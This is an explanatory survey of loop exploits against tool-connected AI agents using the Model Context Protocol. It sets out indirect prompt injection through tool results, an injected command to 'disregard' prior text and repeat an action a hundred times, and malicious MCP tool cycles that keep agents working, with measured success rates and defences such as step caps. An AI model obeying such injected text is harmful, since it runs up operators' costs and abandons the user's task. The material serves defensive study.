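# Loop exploits in MCP-connected AI agents: how injected text keeps an agent from stopping

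## How a tool-connected agent runs and how it decides to stop

A loop exploit is an attack that makes an AI agent repeat or prolong its actions far beyond what its task needs. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as web search or a file editor, and uses the result to choose the next action. The attacker often needs no access to the program, because text that the agent reads while it works can be enough to trigger the attack. The attack may run up a computing bill, leave other users without capacity, or repeat an action such as a payment many times.

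Suppose a user asks an agent what year a bridge opened. The agent searches the web, opens a local history page and finds the year. A notice further down the page says that its dates are provisional and that readers must confirm them on a linked page. The agent opens that page, which gives the same year and has the same notice with another link. The answer has been in the agent's context since the first page, but each new page gives the model a reason to open another.

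### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two work together. The program first assembles the context, which is the model's full input, and sends it to the model. The context contains a system message with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a description of each tool with its parameters. The model returns either a plain reply or a request to call a tool, and the program can tell which from the output's format. If the output is a request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model. Each pass through this loop is a step. A run is all the steps on one task, from the user's request to the final answer or a forced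 stop.

Costa and colleagues also write the loop as a short algorithm. At any point the program can query the model, call a tool, or finish and return a reply. The basic version finishes only when the model's latest message is a plain reply, and it sets no limit on steps or time.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes a typical run in which a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, and in the third step it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth step it writes a short report and requests no tool, which ends the run. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for the company's Copilot command-line agent, where the program executes whatever the model requests and the model decides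 when to stop. OpenAI's *Running agents* adds a case where the model hands the task to another agent and the loop continues there.

Instructions, tool definitions, calls and results accumulate in the context over a run. When the context nears the model's limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. In a long run, the user's own words about when to stop can therefore be lost while the latest tool results remain.

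### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that without a common standard, developers had to rebuild the same tools for each platform.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent and holds the conversation. It creates a separate client within the application for each server. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's machine or anywhere on the internet.

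Two exchanges between client and server matter for loop exploits. The client sends a tools/list request to get the server's list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The client uses tools/call to send a call the model has chosen and receive the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this design "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call tools by itself, though the specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

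Older accounts of MCP describe a client that reads the tool descriptions once, when it connects. That was accurate for earlier versions of the protocol, which opened each connection with a handshake. The version dated 28 July 2026, which the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls the latest, removed the handshake and the sessions that followed it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list also no longer varies from one connection to the next. The client requests the list and may keep a copy for as long as the server declares it fresh. In the Python toolkit, that period is zero milliseconds by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Host programs also differ in when they show the descriptions to the model, and Anthropic's toolkit now loads MCP tool definitions on demand by default. None of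 this hinders an attacker much, because the description still reaches the model before the first call to the tool, and the server can change it later.

Tool descriptions and results both end up in the model's context, mostly as text. Zhang and colleagues describe how the client's tool names and descriptions go into the system prompt alongside the developer's instructions, while each result goes into the observations the model uses to plan its next step. A description can therefore influence the model before the tool runs, while a result can influence it only after a call but then stays in the history.

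Some ordinary features of the Model Context Protocol lead to further calls. When a tool fails, the client should pass the error text to the model so that the model can correct its request and retry. A server may also reply that it needs more input, and the client then repeats the original call with the answers attached. Both features are useful, but they also give a server a legitimate way to withhold a result. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls and advises clients to set timeouts. But a rate limit only slows calls down, and a timeout ends one call without ending the run. The rate limit also depends on the server, which in some attacks belongs to the attacker.

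The architecture prevents a server from reading the whole conversation or looking into other servers, but one server's text can still influence how the model uses another server's tools. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) noted that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk is a property of the session, not of any single server.

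### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in material that the agent will fetch while working, such as a web page, a document or a tool result. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent e-mails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a private message to a stranger. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier research dealt mostly with leaks and unauthorised actions like this and paid little attention to attacks on the agent's decision to stop. However, Costa and colleagues had already listed extra turns and needless use of costly tools among the goals an attacker might have.

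Models are open to injection because they receive instructions and data in the same string. The agent's program keeps the history as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). Before every model call, it turns the list into one string, with tags to mark where each role begins. A well-built database program uses code to keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model receives both through one channel and follows the tags only because it was trained to.

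*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) divides the habit of ignoring injected instructions into two parts. The model must recognise that a web page is tool output, and it must then give that output less authority than the user's request. Either part can fail, and the model's behaviour alone doesn't show which one did. The paper also cites earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks, which adjust their text to the target, reached success rates near 100% on models with almost perfect scores on injection benchmarks. Models ignore many injections, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore any particular one.

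Separating instructions from data is not enough to prevent every loop exploit. The notice on the bridge page contains no command unrelated to the task, and a careful researcher would sometimes be right to follow such a notice. Even a model that made the separation perfectly would have to use the data to judge whether it had found enough, and false data about what remains to be done can mislead that judgement without any instruction.

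### How a run ends

Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways a run can end without being forced to stop: the model judges the task complete, the model stops requesting tools, or an outside check succeeds. They find that the vast majority of production systems rely on the model's judgement or on the absence of tool calls.

Where the model judges whether the task is done, the program explicitly prompts it to do so. Xu and colleagues give AutoGPT and LangChain, two widely known agent frameworks, as examples. GitHub's agent has a related signal, which the model sends to mark the whole task as complete. In the agent's autopilot mode, which runs without a person at hand, the program checks for this signal. If the model stops without sending it, the program inserts a message that the task is not yet complete and restarts the loop. This guards against the agent stopping too early, but the reminder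 could also reinforce planted text that convinces the model that work remains.

In the loops that Anthropic and OpenAI document, the run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, and the program returns that reply to the user. The model isn't asked to judge whether the task is done, but it still decides whether to request another tool after reading the same context, including any planted text. Someone who can write into that context can therefore influence when the run ends under either method.

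An outside check, such as a unit test, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval, can be independent of the context, but only if program code or a person acts on the result. In Anthropic's example, the tests pass in the third step, but their output is just another tool result for the model to read, and the run ends only in the fourth step, when the model replies without a tool call. If a program ran the tests and halted the agent when they passed, the model would no longer decide when to stop. Even then, an attacker who can edit the tests, for instance as a contributor to a shared repository, could add one that never passes.

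Xu and colleagues found some evidence that agents resist planted text better on tasks with checkable answers. They ran agents built on eight models through 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that call for browsing and file handling. Text that posed as a system directive multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology tasks but by only 1.68 on mathematics tasks, where the model can more easily verify its own answer. Other results fit this pattern less well. Text that praised the agent and encouraged it to explore further multiplied steps by 3.71 on history tasks but by only 1.68 on science tasks, although the paper counts scientific research among the open-ended and more exposed kinds. The researchers simulated the tool results to avoid dead links and rate limits, so the figures describe how models react, not how a deployed product would fare. The model also still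 judged its own progress in these runs, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a program did the checking.

### Useful iteration, prolonged runs and endless loops

An agent can run for a long time without anything being wrong. According to Anthropic, an agent asked to refactor a module and update its tests can make dozens of tool calls in a row, because the model adjusts after each result. Iteration is useful as long as the steps bring the task closer to completion, whether by finding new information, changing a file or ruling out a hypothesis.

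A prolonged run ends by itself, but much later than the task required. An example is the bridge agent that gives up after thirty pages and reports the right year. Most measurements of loop exploits concern this case, whatever term is used for it. Xu and colleagues call the execution "unbounded", but they count an attack as successful if *T′* > *α* · *T*, where *T* is the step at which the agent stops without the attack, *T′* is the step at which it stops under attack, and *α* is any chosen threshold above 1. An attack can meet that criterion even if every run ends.

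*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a path in an agent's program that can keep triggering costly actions, or actions that keep adding to the agent's stored state, with no effective bound on the repetition. The paper does not count a stop condition that depends on the model's output as an effective bound. A loop that continues "while the model requests tools" usually ends because the model stops requesting them, but nothing guarantees that it will. A limit, meaning a cap that program code enforces whatever the model decides, guarantees that the loop ends if it covers the whole repeated path.

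An observer cannot tell a very long run from an endless one by watching, since an agent at step 200 may stop at step 201. Hou and colleagues therefore examine source code instead of runs. This means they must leave out cases where the code is sound but the agent makes no progress, because detecting them requires understanding what the steps mean.

### Amplification

The amplification factor measures the size of an attack as the steps, tokens or cost under attack divided by the same quantity without it. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token.

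In this example, an agent starts with a context of 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 with each step. It normally takes four steps, three with a tool call and one for the answer. Under attack it takes twelve, eleven of them with a tool call. We assume that input tokens cost $2 per million and each tool call costs one cent, and we ignore the small charge for output tokens.

| | Normal run | Under attack | Amplification factor |
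|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Tokens read | 14,000 | 90,000 | 6.4 |
| Cost | $0.058 | $0.29 | 5 |

The token factor exceeds the step factor because the model rereads the growing history at every step. The cost factor lies between them because the price of a tool call does not depend on the history's length. A factor is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. Xu and colleagues report mainly steps. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), which covers attacks through the text of an MCP server, counts output tokens, the tokens that the model writes. If the agent in the table wrote messages of the same length at every step, its factor in output tokens would be 3.

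The baseline also matters. A factor of 25 on a two-step task means 50 steps, which is fewer than the 120 steps from a factor of 3 on a 40-step task. If a limit stops the attacked run early, the factor reflects that limit and is only a lower bound on what the attack could have done.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker who can only write content that the agent reads has the weakest position, but also the easiest to obtain. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter at least one source the agent encounters and knows the general kind of task. This attacker cannot see the system prompt, change the code or watch the run, so they must prepare the text in advance.

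An attacker who operates a tool server has more power than one who can only plant text in a fixed document. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who runs an MCP server, controls every part of its tools and may advertise it on public platforms where users look for tools, but cannot control the model or intercept the user's request. Such an attacker can write the tool descriptions as well as the results, and can return false errors or text that impersonates the user. The attacker also receives each call and can adapt the next reply to it, which is impossible with a fixed document. Security results for one kind of attacker may not hold for another. For example, Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantees do not extend to a server whose descriptions are hostile.

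An ordinary user can attack an agent that somebody else pays for, such as a company's public support assistant. Hou and colleagues assume that this attacker can supply only normal inputs (requests, documents, links, support tickets) and that the code and tools are not malicious. The motive may be denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the victim's bill for computing and paid services.

Injected text can also come from another agent. When agents delegate work to each other, one agent's reply becomes text in the next agent's context, and Hou and colleagues count delegation decisions among the things that can keep a loop going. The replying agent may only be passing on a sentence from a page it has read, without being under an attacker's control itself.

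## Injected commands to repeat an action

In the simplest loop exploit, a tool result contains an instruction to call the same tool again. Each time the model follows the instruction, the tool returns it again, so the attacker needs to control only one tool's output.

### How the cycle continues

Suppose an agent looks up deliveries through a courier's tool, and an attacker controls what the tool returns. In the first round, the user asks when a parcel will arrive, and the model calls the tool. The tool returns a delivery date followed by an instruction to call it again, and the program appends both to the history. In the second round, the model could answer from the date, but it follows the instruction, and the tool returns the same text. By the third round, the history contains two copies of the instruction and a record of the model following the first. If the model calls the tool again,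 it receives a third copy, and the fourth round starts the same way with a longer history.

The cycle continues only while the program passes the tool's text to the model with the instruction intact and the model follows it. The next result must also contain the instruction, which a hostile server can ensure. A fixed web page can do the same if the instruction is to open that page again. Finally, there must be no outside control that ends the run, such as a cap on steps or a person who must approve each call. In their threat model, Hou and colleagues assume that such safeguards may be missing, disabled or only partly applied to the repeated path. For example, a cap on retries after errors does not limit calls that succeed.

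A small calculation shows how much depends on the model's obedience. If the model obeys each copy of the instruction with the same probability *p*, the expected number of extra calls is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*).

With a cap of ten extra calls, the sum stops at *p*¹⁰.

| Probability of obeying each time | Expected extra calls, no cap | Expected extra calls, cap of ten |
|---|---|---|
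| 50% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.5 |

The cap makes a large difference for a model that nearly always obeys the instruction, but almost none for one that often ignores it. Real rounds are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. A model that has already obeyed many times may be more likely to make the next call, or it may detect the repetition and stop.

An attacker can also inject a single instruction to repeat an action a hundred times. The tool then doesn't have to return anything hostile, but for the loop to continue, the model must keep following an instruction that is further back in the history with every step.

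### Rehberger's test on ChatGPT

In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT with an indirect injection that kept calling a tool. Writing as wunderwuzzi23 in *LLM Apps*, he reported that it put the chatbot into a loop. After a few attempts, he concluded that ChatGPT seemed to allow ten calls in a single conversation turn.

Rehberger did not consider the loop much of a threat to ChatGPT's users. They paid a subscription, so OpenAI would bear the cost of the extra calls. The loop also ended after about ten calls, and users could press a button to stop it earlier. He was more worried about back-end services that read untrusted data and call tools automatically, where he thought costs could rise quickly. The operator of such a service usually pays for what it uses, and because nobody is watching, only the limits its developers built in can stop a loop.

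A cap on calls per turn may not be enough for a back-end service that starts a new turn for every incoming e-mail. With a cap of ten, each e-mail gets its own ten calls, so 1,000 hostile e-mails could cause 10,000 calls. Rehberger did not test a back-end service. His post is a short demonstration with a video and gives no success rate, so it shows that the loop was possible on one product in 2023 but not how reliably it worked.

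Rehberger (2024) returned to the test in *Trust No AI*, which surveys prompt injection under the three aims of information security, namely confidentiality, integrity and availability. He put the self-repeating tool result under availability, which he thought was discussed less often in relation to injection. He now described the ten-call cap as evidence that OpenAI had considered the threat. He also pointed out that imposing extra costs on an operator is itself an attack.

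His recommendations include limits on tokens, running time and each user's requests, human approval of tool calls, and attention to recursion wherever an application uses tools. Most of these work even if the model never detects the injection.

### The *Breaking Agents* experiments

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how often a command to repeat an action made an agent fail. They tested agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude-2, all from 2023 or earlier. The peer-reviewed version (2025) reports the same models and main results, so its evidence is no newer.

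Most of the experiments used an emulator, in which a second language model simulates the tools and generates plausible results. This let the researchers run 144 test cases with 36 toolkits and more than 300 tools without paying for each service. They also built two working agents with LangChain, one to manage a Gmail account and one to analyse data in CSV files.

In the main attack, the researchers added a command to the end of the user's instruction. It told the agent to disregard what came before and repeat its previous action a hundred times. They compared this with two ways of confusing the agent without giving it an order. The first was adversarial noise, meaning changes to the user's text that might disrupt the model's reasoning. They used three existing methods to produce it:

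- SCPN rephrases the instruction with a different sentence structure.
- VIPER replaces letters with characters that look similar.
- GCG appends a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that an optimisation procedure has tuned to push a model towards a chosen output. The researchers tuned it on a different model because they had no access to the internals of the ones they were attacking.

The second way was to show the agent, before its task, misleading examples in which an agent responded to one instruction after another by expressing confusion and asking for confirmation.

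The table gives the share of tasks that agents failed to complete in the emulator.

| Attack | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Injected command | 59.4% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Noise: GCG | 15.5% | 13.2% | 20.0% |
| Noise: SCPN | 14.2% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Noise: VIPER | 15.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |

The 2024 version calls these failure rates "attack success rates", although they include tasks that would have failed anyway. The 2025 version defines attack success as the rise over the failure rate without an attack. By that definition, the injected command's success rate was 44.1% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 23.0% on GPT-4 and 77.6% on Claude-2.

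The agents judged whether they had completed a task. The researchers checked every case without an attack and about a tenth of the attacked ones by hand, and found false-positive rates of 1.3% and 2.1% respectively. The measurement therefore seems reliable, but it covers failure in general, not looping specifically. An agent that repeated an action until it reached its iteration limit counted as a failure, and so did one that abandoned the task. The results don't show how many extra steps the command caused, so they can't be used to calculate an amplification factor.

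The researchers also looked for features that made an agent vulnerable. The number of toolkits an agent used made little difference. All five agents that used Twilio, a communications service, failed under the injected command, and the researchers advise developers to take such differences between toolkits into account. But the Twilio result could easily be due to chance. If each agent had failed with the average probability of 59.4%, all five would have failed about 7% of the time, and there were 36 toolkits in which such a result could appear.

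### Where the command was placed

The emulator results all come from commands placed in the user's own instruction. The researchers used the two working agents to test commands placed elsewhere. Neither agent failed any task without an attack.

| Position of the command to repeat | Gmail agent | CSV agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 90% | 85% |
| Received e-mail or CSV file | 20% | 0% |
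| Agent's memory | 0% | 0% |

The first row describes direct injection, in which the user's message tells the agent to repeat an action. Developers train models to follow their users, so an agent that obeys is doing roughly what its developers intended. This is still a problem for a company whose public agent has hostile users. The second row applies to attackers who can only plant text in material the agent reads.

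Despite the low figure for e-mail, the Gmail agent often followed other instructions planted in e-mails. When the text told it to carry out some other, irrelevant action, the failure rate was 60%. Discussing messages passed between agents, the researchers suggest that a model may ignore an order to repeat previous actions but obey an order to send an e-mail to a given address, because the second is more relevant to its work. If they are right, a planted order to repeat is weak partly because it is hardly relevant to the task, and attackers would do better with text that is.

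The CSV agent resisted the command wherever the researchers put it in the file, including the column headers, and even when the file contained nothing else. They suspect that an agent built for calculations attends less to text in its files. It could still pass the attack on to another agent. When the attacker controlled the CSV agent directly and its output went to a Gmail agent, the Gmail agent failed in 80% of cases. When one Gmail agent passed the command to another, the failure rate was 30%.

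Loops of this kind did not carry over from one run to the next through memory, at least in these two agents. The researchers left a successful attack in an agent's conversation history and then gave the agent ten ordinary instructions, all of which it carried out normally. They also planted false records of an agent repeatedly asking for clarification, which also had no effect.

The paper's best-known figure, from its abstract, is a failure rate above 80% "in multiple scenarios". For loops, the tables contain three such results: 88.1% for Claude-2 in the emulator, 90% for the Gmail agent and 85% for the CSV agent. In all three, the command was in the user's instruction. The attack through another agent reached exactly 80%, and the highest figure for text in an e-mail or a file was 20%. The abstract's claim is accurate, but citing it as the success rate of a hostile web page or tool result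 would be wrong. The experiments also did not test a tool that returns the command again after every call, so they cover the self-repeating result only indirectly.

### Obedience and confusion

An agent can repeat an action without being told to, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues describe as one of the most common natural failures of agents. It happens when the model meets an error or lacks information, can't work out the next step and tries the same thing again. Noise and misleading examples were attempts to cause this confusion on purpose, whereas the injected command relied on the model interpreting an instruction and following it.

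The agents were hard to confuse. SCPN and VIPER had little effect on the failure rates. GCG roughly doubled the rate on Claude-2, from 10.5% to 20.0%, but barely changed it on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The misleading examples had no effect on either working agent, and their reasoning showed that they ignored the examples and followed the real instruction. With the examples moved into the system message, one attack in 20 succeeded.

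With GCG, failures became more frequent as the noise took up more of the prompt, and the researchers suspect that the amount of illogical text mattered more than its optimised wording. With the injected command, they found no strong relation between its share of the prompt and the failure rate, which makes sense because an agent can follow a short command as easily as a long one.

Loops caused by obedience and loops caused by confusion need different defences. A loop caused by obedience depends on an instruction that doesn't come from the user, so a model that recognises the instruction and gives it no authority will stop. A loop caused by confusion may contain no such instruction, and the agent needs either the missing information or a limit that stops it. The failure rate doesn't show which of the two happened in a single failed run.

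### Asking the model to check itself

The researchers tested a defence they call self-examination. Before an agent acts, the program prompts the agent's own model to judge whether the instruction could be harmful or violate policy. They also tried a second prompt, about whether the instruction was meant to make the model malfunction. For comparison, they ran both prompts on attacks from earlier research that tried to steal data or cause direct harm.

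The table shows how often the model flagged the complete prompt, with the user's request and the attack together.

| Attack | Asked about harm or policy | Asked about malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 100% | 69.3% |
| Direct harm | 83.7% | 42.7% |
| Order to repeat an action | 0% | 20.0% |

When the model saw only the attack text, it never flagged the order to repeat, whichever question the researchers asked. An order to repeat an action contains nothing that looks dangerous, and the action may be what the user wanted the first time. The check also examines an instruction's wording before the agent acts on it, while a loop becomes visible only in the sequence of calls that follows. The result may be different with current models, which are much better at recognising injections, but it would still be hard to judge a harmless-looking action from its wording.

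### Newer models

*Breaking Agents* concluded that more advanced models resisted better, and GPT-4 failed less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Later results don't show a steady improvement from one model to the next. Xu and colleagues tried ten fixed kinds of planted text on eight models and found that the text multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, had the highest average at 3.50, but the much newer Grok-4 was close behind at 3.36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.95, Gemini-3-Pro 1.74 and GLM-5 1.31.

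None of the ten texts was a plain order to repeat the last action. The closest was a false system directive requiring further checking, which multiplied steps by 1.63 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 3.80 on Grok-4. In three detailed case studies with GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues also saw the agent dismiss generic text as irrelevant to its task, but text adapted to the task kept it working. This fits the weak effect of the planted order on the Gmail agent, although the two papers use different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly.

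In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested an attack much closer to the self-repeating tool result. In this "direct" attack, a hostile tool answered every call with a block of padding and a prompt to call a tool again. They ran it, along with subtler attacks that varied the text or began with small, ordinary-looking results, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B.

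The direct attack hardly worked as a loop on Llama-3.3-70B, where all nine runs ended within two turns. Over a whole run, the model processed on average 22.6 times as many input tokens as in its first call. The figure was 385.7 for the gradual attack, which started small and grew later. Both figures look large partly because the first call was very short, with a user message of only two to ten tokens. They are also not amplification factors in the usual sense, because the baseline is the first call rather than a normal run. Comparing the two attacks is still informative, because the gradual one kept the agent running for longer.

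The direct attack worked much better elsewhere. The researchers could price 16 of its 54 runs, which cost $1.43 on average, the highest of the six attacks they tried. The nine priced runs without an attack averaged $0.014. The padding accounts for part of that cost, and the prompt to continue was milder than the command in *Breaking Agents*. In the researchers' example, a search tool reports that it has found partial matches and that more are on the next page. The result shows that a tool can still keep some models going by returning a prompt for another call every time, but not that a bare command would do the same.

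There is very little evidence on models released in 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues used Mistral Small 4, released in March 2026, to compare spending limits on legitimate tasks, but it was not one of the six model families in their main attack experiments. Neither their attack experiments nor those of Xu and colleagues included a flagship model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026, so it is unclear how those models respond to tool output that repeatedly includes instructions to make another call.

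## Malicious MCP tools that send the agent in a circle

When researchers planted a bare order to repeat an action in an e-mail or a file, it had little effect, perhaps because it was unrelated to the agent's task. An attacker who runs an MCP server can avoid this weakness by spreading the repetition over several tools. Each tool's result includes a recommendation to use another tool as a sensible next step, and the last tool's result points back to the first tool.

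Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that sorts dates. A hostile server offers the agent three tools, which review a draft, list unusual inputs and revise code. The review tool returns a recommendation to list unusual inputs, the listing tool returns one to revise the code, and the revision tool returns one to review it again. A careful programmer might take all three steps, but the first draft may already have been correct, and none of the results includes a signal that the work is finished.

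### Cycles as directed graphs

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here each point is a tool, and an arrow from A to B means that A's result tells the model to call B next. An agent can go round in three ways:

```
Self-loop           A → A
Multi-step cycle    A → B → C → A
Widening cycle      A → B → C → A   (each lap adds new items to work on)
```

The self-repeating tool result is a self-loop. The date-sorting example is a multi-step cycle, and it would become a widening cycle if every review also required the agent to consider five new kinds of input. In a widening cycle, each lap adds real unfinished work, so a model that checks for remaining work will find some.

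The model can leave a cycle at any point by answering the user. As with a single repeated instruction, the expected number of further calls depends on how often the model obeys, not on how many tools the cycle contains. Splitting a loop over three tools therefore doesn't increase the expected number of calls unless it makes the model obey more often. A plausible recommendation that the model follows 95% of the time leads to 19 further calls on average, or just over six laps of a three-tool cycle. A multi-step cycle also gets past any safeguard that checks only for the same call twice in a row.

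### The fourteen tools

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 malicious tools on three MCP servers and measured how agents behaved when given these tools alongside ordinary ones. They call the result structural overthinking, to distinguish it from attacks that make a model write long answers.

| Type | Tools | What the tools make the agent do | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
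| Repetition | 3 | Write or confirm the same text many times, then call again | Mostly self-loops |
| Forced refinement | 5 | Analyse, validate, refine, verify and finalise a solution, going back whenever an issue turns up | Multi-step cycle with extra arrows back |
| Distraction | 6 | List edge cases, alternative approaches, historical examples, applications and assumptions, whether relevant or not | Widening cycle |

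The refinement tools require very little information about the task. The model fills in the arguments, which include any issues it has found and how confident it is. If the model reports a problem, the tool's reply sends it back a stage. A model asked to look for problems in its own work will usually find some. The final tool doesn't let the agent finish until the reported confidence and completeness are high and the agent has gone through several rounds.

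Lee and colleagues argue that no single step in such a loop looks abnormal. That is fair for the refinement tools, which resemble the checklists many developers give their agents. It is less convincing for the repetition tools, since few legitimate services require a model to write the same marker repeatedly. The tool results also describe the next call as mandatory, which a model trained to ignore instructions in tool output could recognise.

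### The two agents

The first agent was a general ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with 100 ordinary tools. The researchers gave it problems from AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The second was Qwen-Code, a coding agent, with 44 ordinary tools. Thirteen came with the program, 29 from Serena, a server for searching and editing code, and two from Context7, which looks up software documentation. Its problems came from CodeElo, a competitive programming benchmark.

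All the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers left out the commercial services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because deliberately causing loops on them could breach the providers' terms, so the experiments give no direct evidence about GPT, Gemini or Claude.

A session could last 1,000 turns, with up to 20 tool calls in each. These limits are much looser than those of the three agent set-ups compared in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which stop after 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps of LangChain's execution graph, respectively. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested largely autonomous agents and did not systematically evaluate stricter limits.

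### Results for the general agent

The table compares the agent with only ordinary tools to the same agent with the 14 malicious tools added. The token columns give the amplification factor.

| Model | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens | HumanEval accuracy | HumanEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 72.6% → 65.0% | 2.69 | 19.5% → 17.7% | 2.84 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 56.9% → 53.3% | 10.83 | 76.8% → 56.7% | 8.58 |
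| Qwen3-Thinking | 70.1% → 65.0% | 4.71 | 61.0% → 52.4% | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 47.2% → 48.2% | 2.52 | 30.5% → 3.0% | 7.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.1% → 26.9% | 4.05 | 32.3% → 6.7% | 4.55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.9% → 53.8% | 10.77 | 40.9% → 9.2% | 14.59 |

The highest factor, 14.59, is for GLM-4.7 on HumanEval. The median across all three problem sets and six models is about 4.3, which is a better guide to the attack's typical effect.

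On GPQA, five of the six models stayed within eight percentage points of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 11 times as many tokens. An operator who monitored only answer quality could easily miss such an attack. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, with an accuracy of 26.9%, barely better than guessing among four options.

Three models fell below 10% on HumanEval under attack. One possible reason is that an agent can still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question after a long detour, whereas a programming task requires complete, working code. But the scores were strangely low even without the attack. Kimi-K2-Thinking solved 70% of the much harder AIME problems but only 19.5% of HumanEval, so something about the set-up, perhaps the way the agent submitted its code, was probably causing failures unrelated to programming ability. Part of the large drop under attack may have come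 from those failures becoming more common.

The AIME results are too noisy to show much about how the attack affects accuracy. Four models did worse under attack and two did better, including GLM-4.7, which rose from 40% to 60%, a gain of only six correct answers on a 30-question test. Lee and colleagues say they averaged five runs of each experiment, but every AIME score equals a whole number of correct answers out of 30, which would rarely happen with five-run averages. The scores may therefore come from single runs.

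### Results for Qwen-Code

The paper's best-known figure, a token factor of 142.4, comes from the coding agent with MiniMax-M2. It is the average token use with the malicious tools divided by the average without them, over seven problems. The factors for the other models in this table are calculated the same way from the per-problem counts in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Factor over all seven problems | Lowest and highest for one problem |
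|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 142.4 | 12.1 and 609.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 101.3 | 7.4 and 971.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.4 | 2.6 and 286.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 10.9 | 5.2 and 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 and 79.6 |

Some attacked runs continued until the researchers had to kill them. MiniMax-M2's runs seem to have hit a common cutoff, because on five of the seven problems they took about 3,000 seconds and 8.1 million tokens. If so, the 142.4 figure understates how far those runs could have gone.

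Much of the variation comes from how many tokens each problem took without the attack. Under attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 used between 1.1 and 2.6 million tokens on every problem. Its highest factor, 79.6, is for a problem that normally took 14,000 tokens, and its lowest, 2.7, is for one that normally took more than 500,000. One problem accounts for more than half of the tokens MiniMax-M2 used without the attack, and leaving it out would raise the model's overall factor from 142 to 295.

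Seven problems are therefore too few for a stable average. On hard CodeElo problems, models sometimes went into long runs without any attack, so the researchers kept only tasks that the agent could solve within a reasonable budget. This sensibly isolates the effect of the malicious tools, but it also favours problems with small baselines, where the same number of wasted tokens produces a larger relative increase. The Qwen-Code results show that the loops can become enormous, but an operator cannot use them to predict what will happen on ordinary work.

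The token counts include text the model reads as well as text it writes, as the largest run shows. GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one problem in about 32 minutes, or 64,000 a second. No model writes that fast, so most of those tokens must be history that the model read again at every step. Even at 200,000 tokens per call, the run would have needed more than 600 calls to reach that total. A cap of 40 calls would have prevented almost all of that token use.

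### Why suppressing wordy reasoning did not help

Reasoning models often write long passages in which they doubt and recheck their own conclusions. NoWait, an existing method for shortening these passages, blocks words such as "wait", "however", "alternatively" and "again". A model scores every possible token before picking one, and NoWait sets the blocked words' scores to minus infinity so that the model can't choose them. The method doesn't change the model's parameters.

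Lee and colleagues applied NoWait to the attacked agents and found that it did not reliably prevent the loops, even though its blocked words included "check" and "verify", which appear in the names of several malicious tools. A model can request another tool without writing any of the blocked words, and the previous tool's result, already in its context, gives it a reason to do so. NoWait may make each step shorter, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

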